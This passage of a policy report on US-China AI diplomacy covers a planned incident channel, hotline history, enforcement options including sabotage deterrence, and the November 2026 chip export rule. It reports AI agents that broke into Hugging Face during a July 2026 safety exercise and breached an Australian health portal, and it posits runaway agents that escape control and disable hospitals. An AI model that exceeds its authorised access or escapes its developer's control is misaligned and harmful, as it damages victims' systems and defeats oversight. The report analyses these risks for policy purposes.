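By early December, neither government appeared to have published an account of a November session of the dialogue. The presidents' next opportunity to discuss AI is the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December. Trump says Xi will attend, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). Tariffs may dominate that meeting, because the trade truce expires in January.

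### How firm are these commitments?

The table rates each item for obligation, precision and delegation. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Item | Obligation | Precision | Delegation | Could one side tell if the other broke it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | None beyond attending | None | None | There was no promise to break |
| Lima statement, November 2024 | Low: political, but in both governments' accounts | Moderate: one clear subject, no definition of control | None | Hardly, without access to nuclear command systems |
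| AI dialogue, May and September 2026 | Low | Moderate on timing, low on content | None | Yes, if the other side refused to meet |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Low | Low: no published trigger or deadline | None | Only if it learned of the incident some other way |
| Military understanding, November 2026 | Very low: one side's oral account | Low: three versions | None | Almost never |

Only the duty to meet is easy to check, and it is also the easiest to keep. The military understanding would be the hardest to keep, because both armed forces want to act faster than their opponents. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless someone clearly defined which decisions humans must make. An officer who approved 200 targets in an hour would still count as "involved", and foreign intelligence could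 not easily tell that officer from one who examined each target.

### What an incident channel could do without trust

An incident channel can be useful even if each side expects the other to lie sometimes. To use invented figures, suppose an AI agent running in China disables several American hospitals, and American officials think there is a 30% chance that the attack was deliberate. China then calls to say that a company has lost control of the agent. If China would make this call after 80% of real accidents, and would make it falsely after 40% of deliberate attacks, the call should lower the American estimate to about 18%. If no call came, the estimate should rise to about 56%.

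American officials would learn nothing from the call alone if an attacker were as likely to make it as an innocent government. The call would then be useful only if it came with details they could check. For example, China could give the addresses of the servers involved and shut down the agent while American engineers watched the attack stop. An attacker could do this too, but only by giving up the attack.

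A government has the best reason to call when the other country is about to discover the incident anyway. It has much less reason to report a model that escaped its developer's control inside a laboratory and harmed nobody abroad. Such a report might be the most useful warning, but it would reveal a failure and perhaps how advanced the model was.

### What would count as an incident?

Experts disagree about where to set the threshold for using the planned incident channel. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests one trigger could be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during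 research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and would quickly refer anything affecting nuclear command systems to the two countries' leaders.

During a safety exercise in July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. Triolo's trigger would cover this incident, but Chan's probably would not. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal the same year. Neither proposal clearly covers that case, because the victim was outside the United States and China.

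A government also cannot report an incident it doesn't know about. The Hugging Face attack took place on 11–13 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, according to the company's technical report. Triolo says both countries would first need domestic systems that require large AI companies to report serious incidents, and then technical staff to run the channel. Until the United States has such a system, its government might learn about an American company's accident from China.

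### How earlier hotlines performed

China has often declined to answer American calls in a crisis. The two countries set up a direct line between their presidents in 1998. The following year, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, Jiang Zemin refused for days to speak to Bill Clinton. When a Chinese fighter and an American spy plane collided near Hainan in 2001, American diplomats spent about twelve hours trying to get a response while China held the crew. The defence ministries set up a telephone line in 2008, but in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

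Chinese leaders may have wanted to show anger, or may not yet have decided what to say. A better telephone line would solve neither problem. China has also suspended military talks as punishment, as it did in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. By spring 2023 the two governments had almost no active channels apart from meetings between their most senior officials, according to Pacific Forum (2024). By the end of 2024 they had more than 20 channels, but most were for ordinary business in calmer times.

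Some calls between the two militaries did get through. After intelligence reports that Chinese leaders feared an American attack, the top American general, Mark Milley, called his Chinese counterpart in October 2020 and January 2021 to say that the United States was not planning one.

The American and Soviet governments used their hotline more readily. During the 1967 Middle East war, Lyndon Johnson used it to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying to help a damaged ship, a flight that Soviet officers might otherwise have mistaken for an attack. In 1971 the two countries signed an agreement to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that could lead to a nuclear explosion. From 1988 dedicated centres in both capitals exchanged routine notifications, so staff would already have used the system before any emergency.

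An AI channel could copy both features. The governments could list the incidents that require a call, and technical staff could exchange regular test messages and reports of minor incidents. Neither measure would force Chinese leaders to answer in a political crisis, but engineers might be able to pass on the address of a runaway agent before their leaders had agreed on a position.

### Who would do the work?

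Asia Society describes a gap between expertise and authority in both governments. Bessent and He Lifeng are close to their presidents, which helps, but neither runs an organisation that tests models or commands troops. Bessent's small staff would have to coordinate many other agencies. Because AI is under the trade talks, a tariff dispute could also interrupt the work on safety.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the main American testing body for frontier models, can only make recommendations. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head after four days because he had worked for Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told the center to stop publishing evaluations while they implemented the presidential order on frontier models. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American nuclear weapons, has run classified tests of Anthropic's models for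 nuclear risks since April 2024.

China has no direct equivalent of either body. The internet regulator controls chatbot registration, other ministries control industry and planning, and the armed forces follow AI through their own organisations. The China AI Safety and Development Association does not test models itself, though members such as Shanghai AI Lab do. The foreign and commerce ministries can negotiate but cannot direct the military or the security services. So even if He Lifeng and Bessent put the Shenzhen understanding in writing, other officials would have to turn it into orders.

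These obstacles are real but probably not decisive. Both governments could name a small technical team within weeks if their leaders wanted one, and a team could compare test methods without power over any company.

### What each side wants to keep off the table

The United States wants to keep its chip controls out of the talks. According to CSIS, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the presidents did not discuss the controls in Beijing. Washington tightened them three days before the Shenzhen meeting. China would like to discuss the controls but does not want to accept safety reviews designed in Washington. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also says governance should not become a closed club of technological powers. That view could limit how much China is willing to settle with the United States alone.

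Even exchanging test methods is sensitive. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment points out in ChinaTalk that learning to test for a dangerous capability can help a developer build it. He still favours sharing fairly general methods, because Chinese laboratories test much less for such dangers than American ones, and a dangerous Chinese model could harm Americans. Asia Society thinks the risks from biological, chemical and nuclear weapons may be the easiest place to start, since neither government wants terrorists to acquire them.

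Cyber attacks are harder to discuss because both governments carry them out. After the Beijing summit, Trump said that Xi had raised American attacks on China, and added, "what they do, we do too". Such operations could also weaken the incident channel. If an AI agent used for spying escaped control, the government responsible could not warn the other side without admitting the operation. It would probably stay silent unless the damage threatened to become severe.

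## What can be done when a powerful state breaks the rules or stays out?

Other governments can penalize the United States or China for breaking an AI agreement, but nobody can force either country to keep one. The most useful penalties would be quick and reversible, and would not need a vote at the United Nations. Governments would often have to impose them on incomplete evidence, so they would need to decide in advance how to respond to a suspected violation.

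### Why the usual routes fail

The UN Security Council can order sanctions against most countries, but each of its five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto them. The UN Charter requires a state to abstain from some votes on its own disputes, but not from votes on sanctions. In 2022 Russia vetoed a resolution against its invasion of Ukraine. In the General Assembly, 141 countries then voted to demand that Russia withdraw, but the Assembly had no power to enforce the demand.

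An international court can rule on a dispute between two states only if both consent. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in the 1980s, and the People's Republic of China has never accepted it. Both countries could accept a court's authority over a single AI treaty, but the loser could still ignore the judgment, as both have done before. The winner could then appeal to the Security Council, where the loser would have a veto.

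Governments can impose sanctions without the UN, but the results are mixed. Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007), in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, judged about a third of some 200 cases at least partly successful, rising to about half when the aims were modest. Robert Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, re-examined the 40 cases that an earlier edition of their study had counted as successes and accepted only five.

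Most of the targets were also much weaker than the United States or China, which can both hurt any country that sanctions them. China produces 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in semiconductors, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). In 2025, its export controls on minerals helped make the United States back down in a trade war. Countries that punished the United States would risk losing access to its market, its banks, and the American chips and cloud services that their own AI industries depend on.

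### Suspending the agreement or its benefits

The simplest response to a breach is to stop complying too. If one party seriously breaches a treaty between two states, the other may suspend all or part of it. After Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, the United States stopped sending it data on American missiles and launchers. Both governments said they would still respect the limits on warheads, so the American response did not restart the arms race.

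An AI treaty could allow similar partial steps, such as suspending visits to data centres. But both sides would then lose information when they had more need of it. Suspending the limits themselves would be a stronger threat, but a government that believes unrestricted training could end in catastrophe will hesitate to follow through.

The other members could also deny the offender the benefits they share. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation, and other suppliers gradually cut India off. India built nuclear weapons anyway, and in 2008 the supplier countries exempted it from their main restriction, largely because the United States wanted a closer partnership. For AI, the benefits might include chips, cloud computing or joint research. Members should be wary of withholding safety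 research, since a careless rival without good safety methods would endanger them too.

### Trade measures and market access

The Montreal Protocol shows how members can put pressure on a state that never joined. From 1990 members had to ban imports of the main ozone-destroying chemicals from non-members, and from 1993 they had to ban exports to non-members too. They also restricted imports of products such as refrigerators that contained the chemicals. A non-member could avoid these measures by showing that it followed the same limits. The restrictions gave companies less reason to move factories to countries outside the treaty.

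China joined the Montreal Protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. Members had agreed in 1990 to create a fund to pay developing countries' costs, so the protocol's limits on trade with non-members don't fully explain why the two countries joined. An AI version could bar models from non-member countries unless they passed the members' safety tests. Unlike refrigerators made with CFCs, open-weight models can be downloaded without passing through customs, so the ban would mainly affect companies that sell AI services openly.

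A single country with a large market can impose conditions without a treaty. For years, China refused to let American inspectors examine the auditors of Chinese companies listed on US stock exchanges. Under a 2020 US law, the companies would be removed from the exchanges after three years without inspections. The two governments reached a deal in August 2022, and that December the American regulator said it had received full access for the first time.

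This is one of the best precedents for inspections in China, because a deadline and a credible commercial penalty led Beijing to change a policy it had defended on national security grounds. But two weeks before the deal, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina, announced they would leave the New York exchange. An AI laboratory with military customers could likewise give up the American market to avoid inspection.

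### Sanctions that return automatically

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a way around the Security Council veto, which diplomats called "snapback". The Council lifted its sanctions, but any participant in the deal could report serious non-compliance. The sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. If a permanent member vetoed that vote, the sanctions would come back.

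Even an automatic penalty needs governments that are willing to apply it. The United States tried to use the procedure in 2020, two years after leaving the deal, but 13 of the Council's 15 members said it no longer had the right and ignored the attempt. Britain, France and Germany triggered the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions formally returned a month later. China and Russia declared the return invalid.

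Neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to accept UN snapback against itself, but they already use something similar with each other. China has suspended, but not repealed, its ban on selling gallium and other minerals to the United States. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that the current suspension ends on 27 January 2027, about two weeks after the trade truce does. The ban then returns unless China acts. An AI agreement could work the same way, with chip licences that expire every six months unless inspectors have received the access they were due.

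The main weakness is that governments would have an incentive to let the agreement lapse over unrelated disputes. A president angry about tariffs could refuse to renew a licence even if the inspectors were satisfied. The conditions for renewal would need to be separate from the trade talks.

### The threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a much more aggressive deterrent. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then led the data company Scale AI. They argue that if one state seemed close to dominating the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and say the leading powers are already in this position.

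A rival could begin by spying, then secretly corrupt a training run, openly launch a cyberattack on a data centre's power supply, and finally bomb the building. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend making these steps clear in advance and building data centres away from cities, to make an attack less likely to start a wider war. This threat of sabotage does not require trust or a treaty, and it puts at risk the project a cheating government wants to finish.

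Sabotage has precedents, but mostly against weaker states. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged around 1,000 Iranian centrifuges and delayed the enrichment programme without stopping it. In the early 1960s, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities before its first bomb test. They decided against it, even though China could not yet retaliate with nuclear weapons. Attacking Chinese facilities would be far riskier now that it can.

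*Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), by RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, questions the analogy between sabotaging AI projects and nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an obvious attack, whereas sabotage would come first, in peacetime, against a project its owner might regard as commercial or defensive. The owner could then retaliate, or move the work to hidden and better protected sites.

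The saboteur must also know when to act. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that states could miss a breakthrough, or could attack because of a false alarm. David Abecassis of MIRI suggests in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the red line should come well before AI systems start to improve themselves rapidly, because after that point a rival might have too little time to respond. But an earlier red line would also cover more of ordinary AI research, so a government would have to risk war over a smaller danger.

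A government can be deterred without being sure its rival would attack, and fear of sabotage may already discourage some reckless projects. But sabotage is a poor way to enforce a treaty, except against an imminent and very grave danger. If one party sabotaged the other's data centres on mere suspicion, the other would be unlikely to keep admitting its inspectors.

### The November 2026 rules on chips abroad

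Export controls are the strongest instrument the United States now uses. On 16 November 2026, just before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department released a rule on Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries. It took effect on 19 November.

According to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule requires exporters to have a licence to supply advanced chips to some foreign data centres. They need one if they know that the data centre will give companies based in China, or in certain other countries, more computing power than roughly 760 Nvidia H100s provide. At the rate used in earlier examples, that many chips could complete about 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 290 days, somewhat less than the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

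The rule also covers chips that foreign companies already own. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre needs a licence if it later starts to provide the restricted service. Those that already provide it have 90 days to get one. Separately, most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence for advanced chips, whatever they plan to use them for. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt from this requirement if their suppliers report to the government every month.

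China gets an estimated 24% of its AI computing power by renting abroad and another 22% through smuggling, according to figures from the think tank IFP in Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. Strict enforcement could therefore have a large effect, and some effects appeared within days. The Independent Singapore's *Nvidia blocks chip shipments to Singapore, Malaysia* relays a report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending servers to four Southeast Asian countries while they worked out how to comply.

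The affected governments have limited room to resist. A Malaysian minister said "We will comply", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. The bank CIMB estimated that, in its worst case, the rule could reduce Malaysia's growth by 0.19 percentage points in 2027.

American courts may be a bigger obstacle. The Commerce Department had advised that renting out computing power was outside its export rules, and had supported a bill to extend its authority. Congress has not passed the bill. WilmerHale therefore has some doubt that the department can legally impose every part of the rule.

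### How Beijing responded

The day after the rule's release, China's commerce ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls and departing from what the two presidents had agreed, and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). A week later, the ministry extended the suspension of its minerals ban by two months.

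China's restraint is consistent with fear of more export controls, but also with a plan to retaliate later. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at Natixis, said in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* that China needed to stop a "spiral of additional export controls" and should preserve the trade truce by not restoring its rare earth restrictions. But the short extension also kept the minerals ban available as a threat for January.

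The rule is a poor test of whether pressure works, because Washington may not have designed it to get anything from China. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) notes that Trump often takes such action before meeting Xi, but also that the Commerce Department faced domestic pressure over reports that it had ignored chip smuggling. The US government did not publicly offer to relax the rule in return for any Chinese commitment on AI safety.

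### Does China still want American chips?

The H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese companies can buy with a licence. AsiaOne reports that in November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a "paucity of orders" from China. He said China was trying to build its own chip industry but was probably many years behind. If Chinese buyers really didn't want the H200, an offer to sell more would be worth little in negotiations.

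Sales were small at first. A US official told Congress in July that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). But from December 2025 to May 2026, companies applied for licences to export 3.4 million advanced Nvidia and AMD chips to China, and the US government approved 879,000 (The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026)). Alibaba alone sought about 950,000 and got approval for 75,000, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*.

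Companies may have sought licences for more chips than they expected to buy. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from H200 sales to China in the quarter ending in October. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 chips, far fewer than the number approved. Nvidia has since stopped all H200 shipments to China, including those that Washington had approved.

The Chinese government also affects demand. It did not allow H200 sales until mid-2026, so the low early figures partly reflect its decision rather than what Chinese engineers wanted. Chinese companies also went to considerable trouble to rent better chips abroad. The evidence suggests they still want advanced American chips, while their government wants them to depend less on the second-best ones.

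### Do export controls work as leverage?

McGuire's case for tightening controls before negotiating depends on a larger American lead making Beijing want limits on both sides. So far, there has been no simple link between controls and talks. The presidents agreed to open an AI dialogue in May 2026, after Washington had loosened its rules on the H200 chip. The Shenzhen summit still went ahead after Washington tightened its rules on rented chips in November.

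Chinese companies and experts want relief from the controls. Their most frequent request to Asia Society was that Washington remove companies from its sanctions and export-control lists, but they doubted that the United States would honour an agreement. Congress could also prevent any promised relief, and Democrats there are pressing for stricter chip controls.

A control works as leverage only if it depends on whether the target state complies with the agreement. In the report's earlier model of cheating, with T = 20, R = 3, P = 1 and d = 0.9, the chance of detection had to be at least 94% per period to deter a breach. If the other side could also impose a penalty worth 2 per period after catching the cheat, the required chance would fall to 47%. But if it imposed the same penalty whether or not the state complied, the required chance would stay at 94%.

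Permanent controls can also help by leaving a state that cheats with fewer chips for a secret project. If that reduced T from 20 to 10, the required chance of detection would fall to 39%. The United States therefore has to choose between denying China a particular chip now to slow it down and supplying the chip so that it can threaten to stop. Critics say that tighter controls give up leverage. They are right that the United States can't threaten to cut off a chip it already withholds, but it could still offer to lift the controls.

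The controls may plausibly speed up Chinese self-sufficiency, but the effect is hard to measure because China was already subsidising its chip industry before the main controls began in 2022. Practitioners told Asia Society that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind the leaders, and that Chinese companies still trained their best models largely on foreign hardware. Projections in the US Congress put Chinese chips at the H200's level in 2028. If that is right, the controls are delaying China's progress, but they will provide less leverage as Chinese chips improve.

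Some people in Chinese laboratories also argue that controls leave them less computing power for safety tests. They have an interest in saying so. Testing normally takes much less compute than training, and a laboratory that treats safety as a regulatory chore might spend any extra chips on a larger model. Still, a company with too few chips has a reason to test less. The November rule has an exception for systems that recommend products or content, and Washington could add one for safety tests. Inspectors would need to check that nobody used the exempted chips for training.

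The controls could also make a later agreement harder to verify. Industry officials told Mint that some smaller companies may find it more profitable to smuggle their chips into China if they lose their Chinese customers. Inspectors could find those chips more easily in a Malaysian data centre than in a hidden Chinese one.

A small exchange would test leverage better. Asia Society suggests conditionally removing a few less sensitive companies from the American lists, along with a set of safety tests that both countries recognise. Washington could relist the companies if China did not cooperate. If China refused even this offer, there would be less reason to think that relief from controls could win a larger concession.

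### From suspicion to response

Suppose, using invented details, that the United States and China have agreed to limit AI training. American satellites photograph new cooling equipment at a Chinese factory that China never declared as a data centre. The factory could hold 10,000 chips, enough to finish a forbidden training run in 290 days.

American analysts initially put the chance of a breach at 10%. They would expect to see such equipment at 80% of hidden data centres and 20% of similar ordinary factories, so seeing it raises their estimate to about 31%. The United States asks to visit, and China refuses, saying that the factory makes military parts. If 90% of guilty governments and 50% of innocent ones would refuse, the refusal raises the estimate to 44%. A breach is now a serious suspicion but still less likely than not.

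A false accusation would make later accusations harder to pursue. In 1993 the United States claimed that a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship waited at sea for weeks before inspectors searched it in Saudi Arabia and found none. The United States refused to apologise. Chinese officials could use this case to justify refusing an inspection, and other governments would want strong evidence before supporting another accusation.

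Delay could be just as damaging. Suppose the satellites detect the site 60 days after training begins. If analysts then need 30 days, talks with China take 45 and persuading allies takes 90, new sanctions would start on day 225 and have only 65 days to work before the run finished.

Allies might also disagree. The United States could share the photographs with them, but perhaps not reports from an informant inside the factory. The Dutch government might hesitate to cut off chipmaking equipment, and Malaysia might not want to lose more data-centre business. American officials could also disagree among themselves. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting of the November chip rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of a split within the government.

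The parties could reduce these problems by matching the response to the strength of the evidence. Acting makes sense when the chance of a breach is greater than C/(C + B), where C is the harm done by acting against an innocent state and B is the benefit of acting against a guilty one. If pausing chip licences has C = 2 and B = 6, the chance must be above 25%. If sabotage has C = 90 and B = 10, the chance must be above 90%. If the chance is 44%, the United States should pause the licences but not sabotage the factory.

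Deadlines would also help. If China had three days to answer a question and another 14 to admit inspectors, an automatic pause in licences could begin around day 107. To protect military secrets, inspectors from a neutral country could look only for AI chips and report only whether they found any. The licences would resume if they found none.

China would need the same rights. If it suspected an American site of breaking the rules, it could withhold minerals, but it could not cut off American companies' supply of advanced chips. Chinese negotiators might therefore insist on automatic, similarly severe penalties for both countries, or refuse penalties altogether.

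### Going ahead without China

States that want an agreement could start without China or wait until it joins. If they wait, China can delay the rules indefinitely, and other developers can keep racing in the meantime. If they go ahead, China may see the agreement as directed against it and refuse to accept rules it did not help write.

The case for starting early is strongest if the United States takes part. The United States and its partners dominate the chip supply chain, so members could require that new chips go only to places that followed the rules. Of the eight proposals for AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, three include export controls on AI chips, but only one would restrict non-members' access to cloud computing. The November rule shows that a government can at least attempt this.

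Without the United States, willing countries would still have some important suppliers and a large market, but too little computing power to limit most frontier training.

A coalition that stopped training more powerful models would also give outsiders a chance to catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both halted but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, they expect someone else to catch up in perhaps a couple of years. These are rough guesses, but they suggest that China would need to join a halt quickly and that nearly all other countries would need to join eventually.

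The 1997 convention against anti-personnel mines went ahead without the United States, Russia or China, and more than 160 states joined. But Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states withdrew when Russia seemed more threatening. States may abandon a limit that puts them at a military disadvantage when a country outside the agreement threatens them.

A coalition could guard against this by delaying its most demanding rules until enough countries had joined. The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after ratification by at least 11 states that accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals. An AI treaty could set its threshold as a share of the world's computing power. By the UN panel's figures for large supercomputers, the United States and nearly all other countries could reach an 80% threshold without China, but a 90% threshold would require both the United States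 and China. Testing and reporting rules could start earlier, and China could help revise the treaty before joining.

### Rules worth keeping alone

Like outside testing, some other rules benefit a country even when its rivals do nothing. The table gives rough judgements from the point of view of a country with frontier developers.

| Rule | Worth keeping if China stays out? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Yes | They can find dangers to the country's own people |
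| Protection of model weights | Yes | A rival outside the agreement may try to steal them |
| Incident reports to the government | Yes | Officials learn of failures sooner |
| Human control over nuclear launches | Yes | It reduces the danger from faults in the country's own systems |
| A register of AI chips | Mostly | It shows where domestic chips go, but not what China has |
| Limits on publishing dangerous models | Partly | Users may be able to download a foreign one |
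| A cap on training | Only while the country has a safe lead | Rivals can catch up |
| A complete halt | Rarely | It gives up the lead without stopping the race |

The first four rules can still slow developers down, so a government has to keep the delays reasonable. A two-week test uses up little of a six-month lead, while a five-month test uses up most of it. Governments could avoid some of the delay by testing models during training.

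The last two rows depend on how dangerous the next models seem. A government that thought its next model was likely to escape control should stop building it even if China continued, because building it would harm its own citizens first. It would still face the danger from China's project, but it would have avoided causing the disaster itself and gained some time to persuade Beijing.
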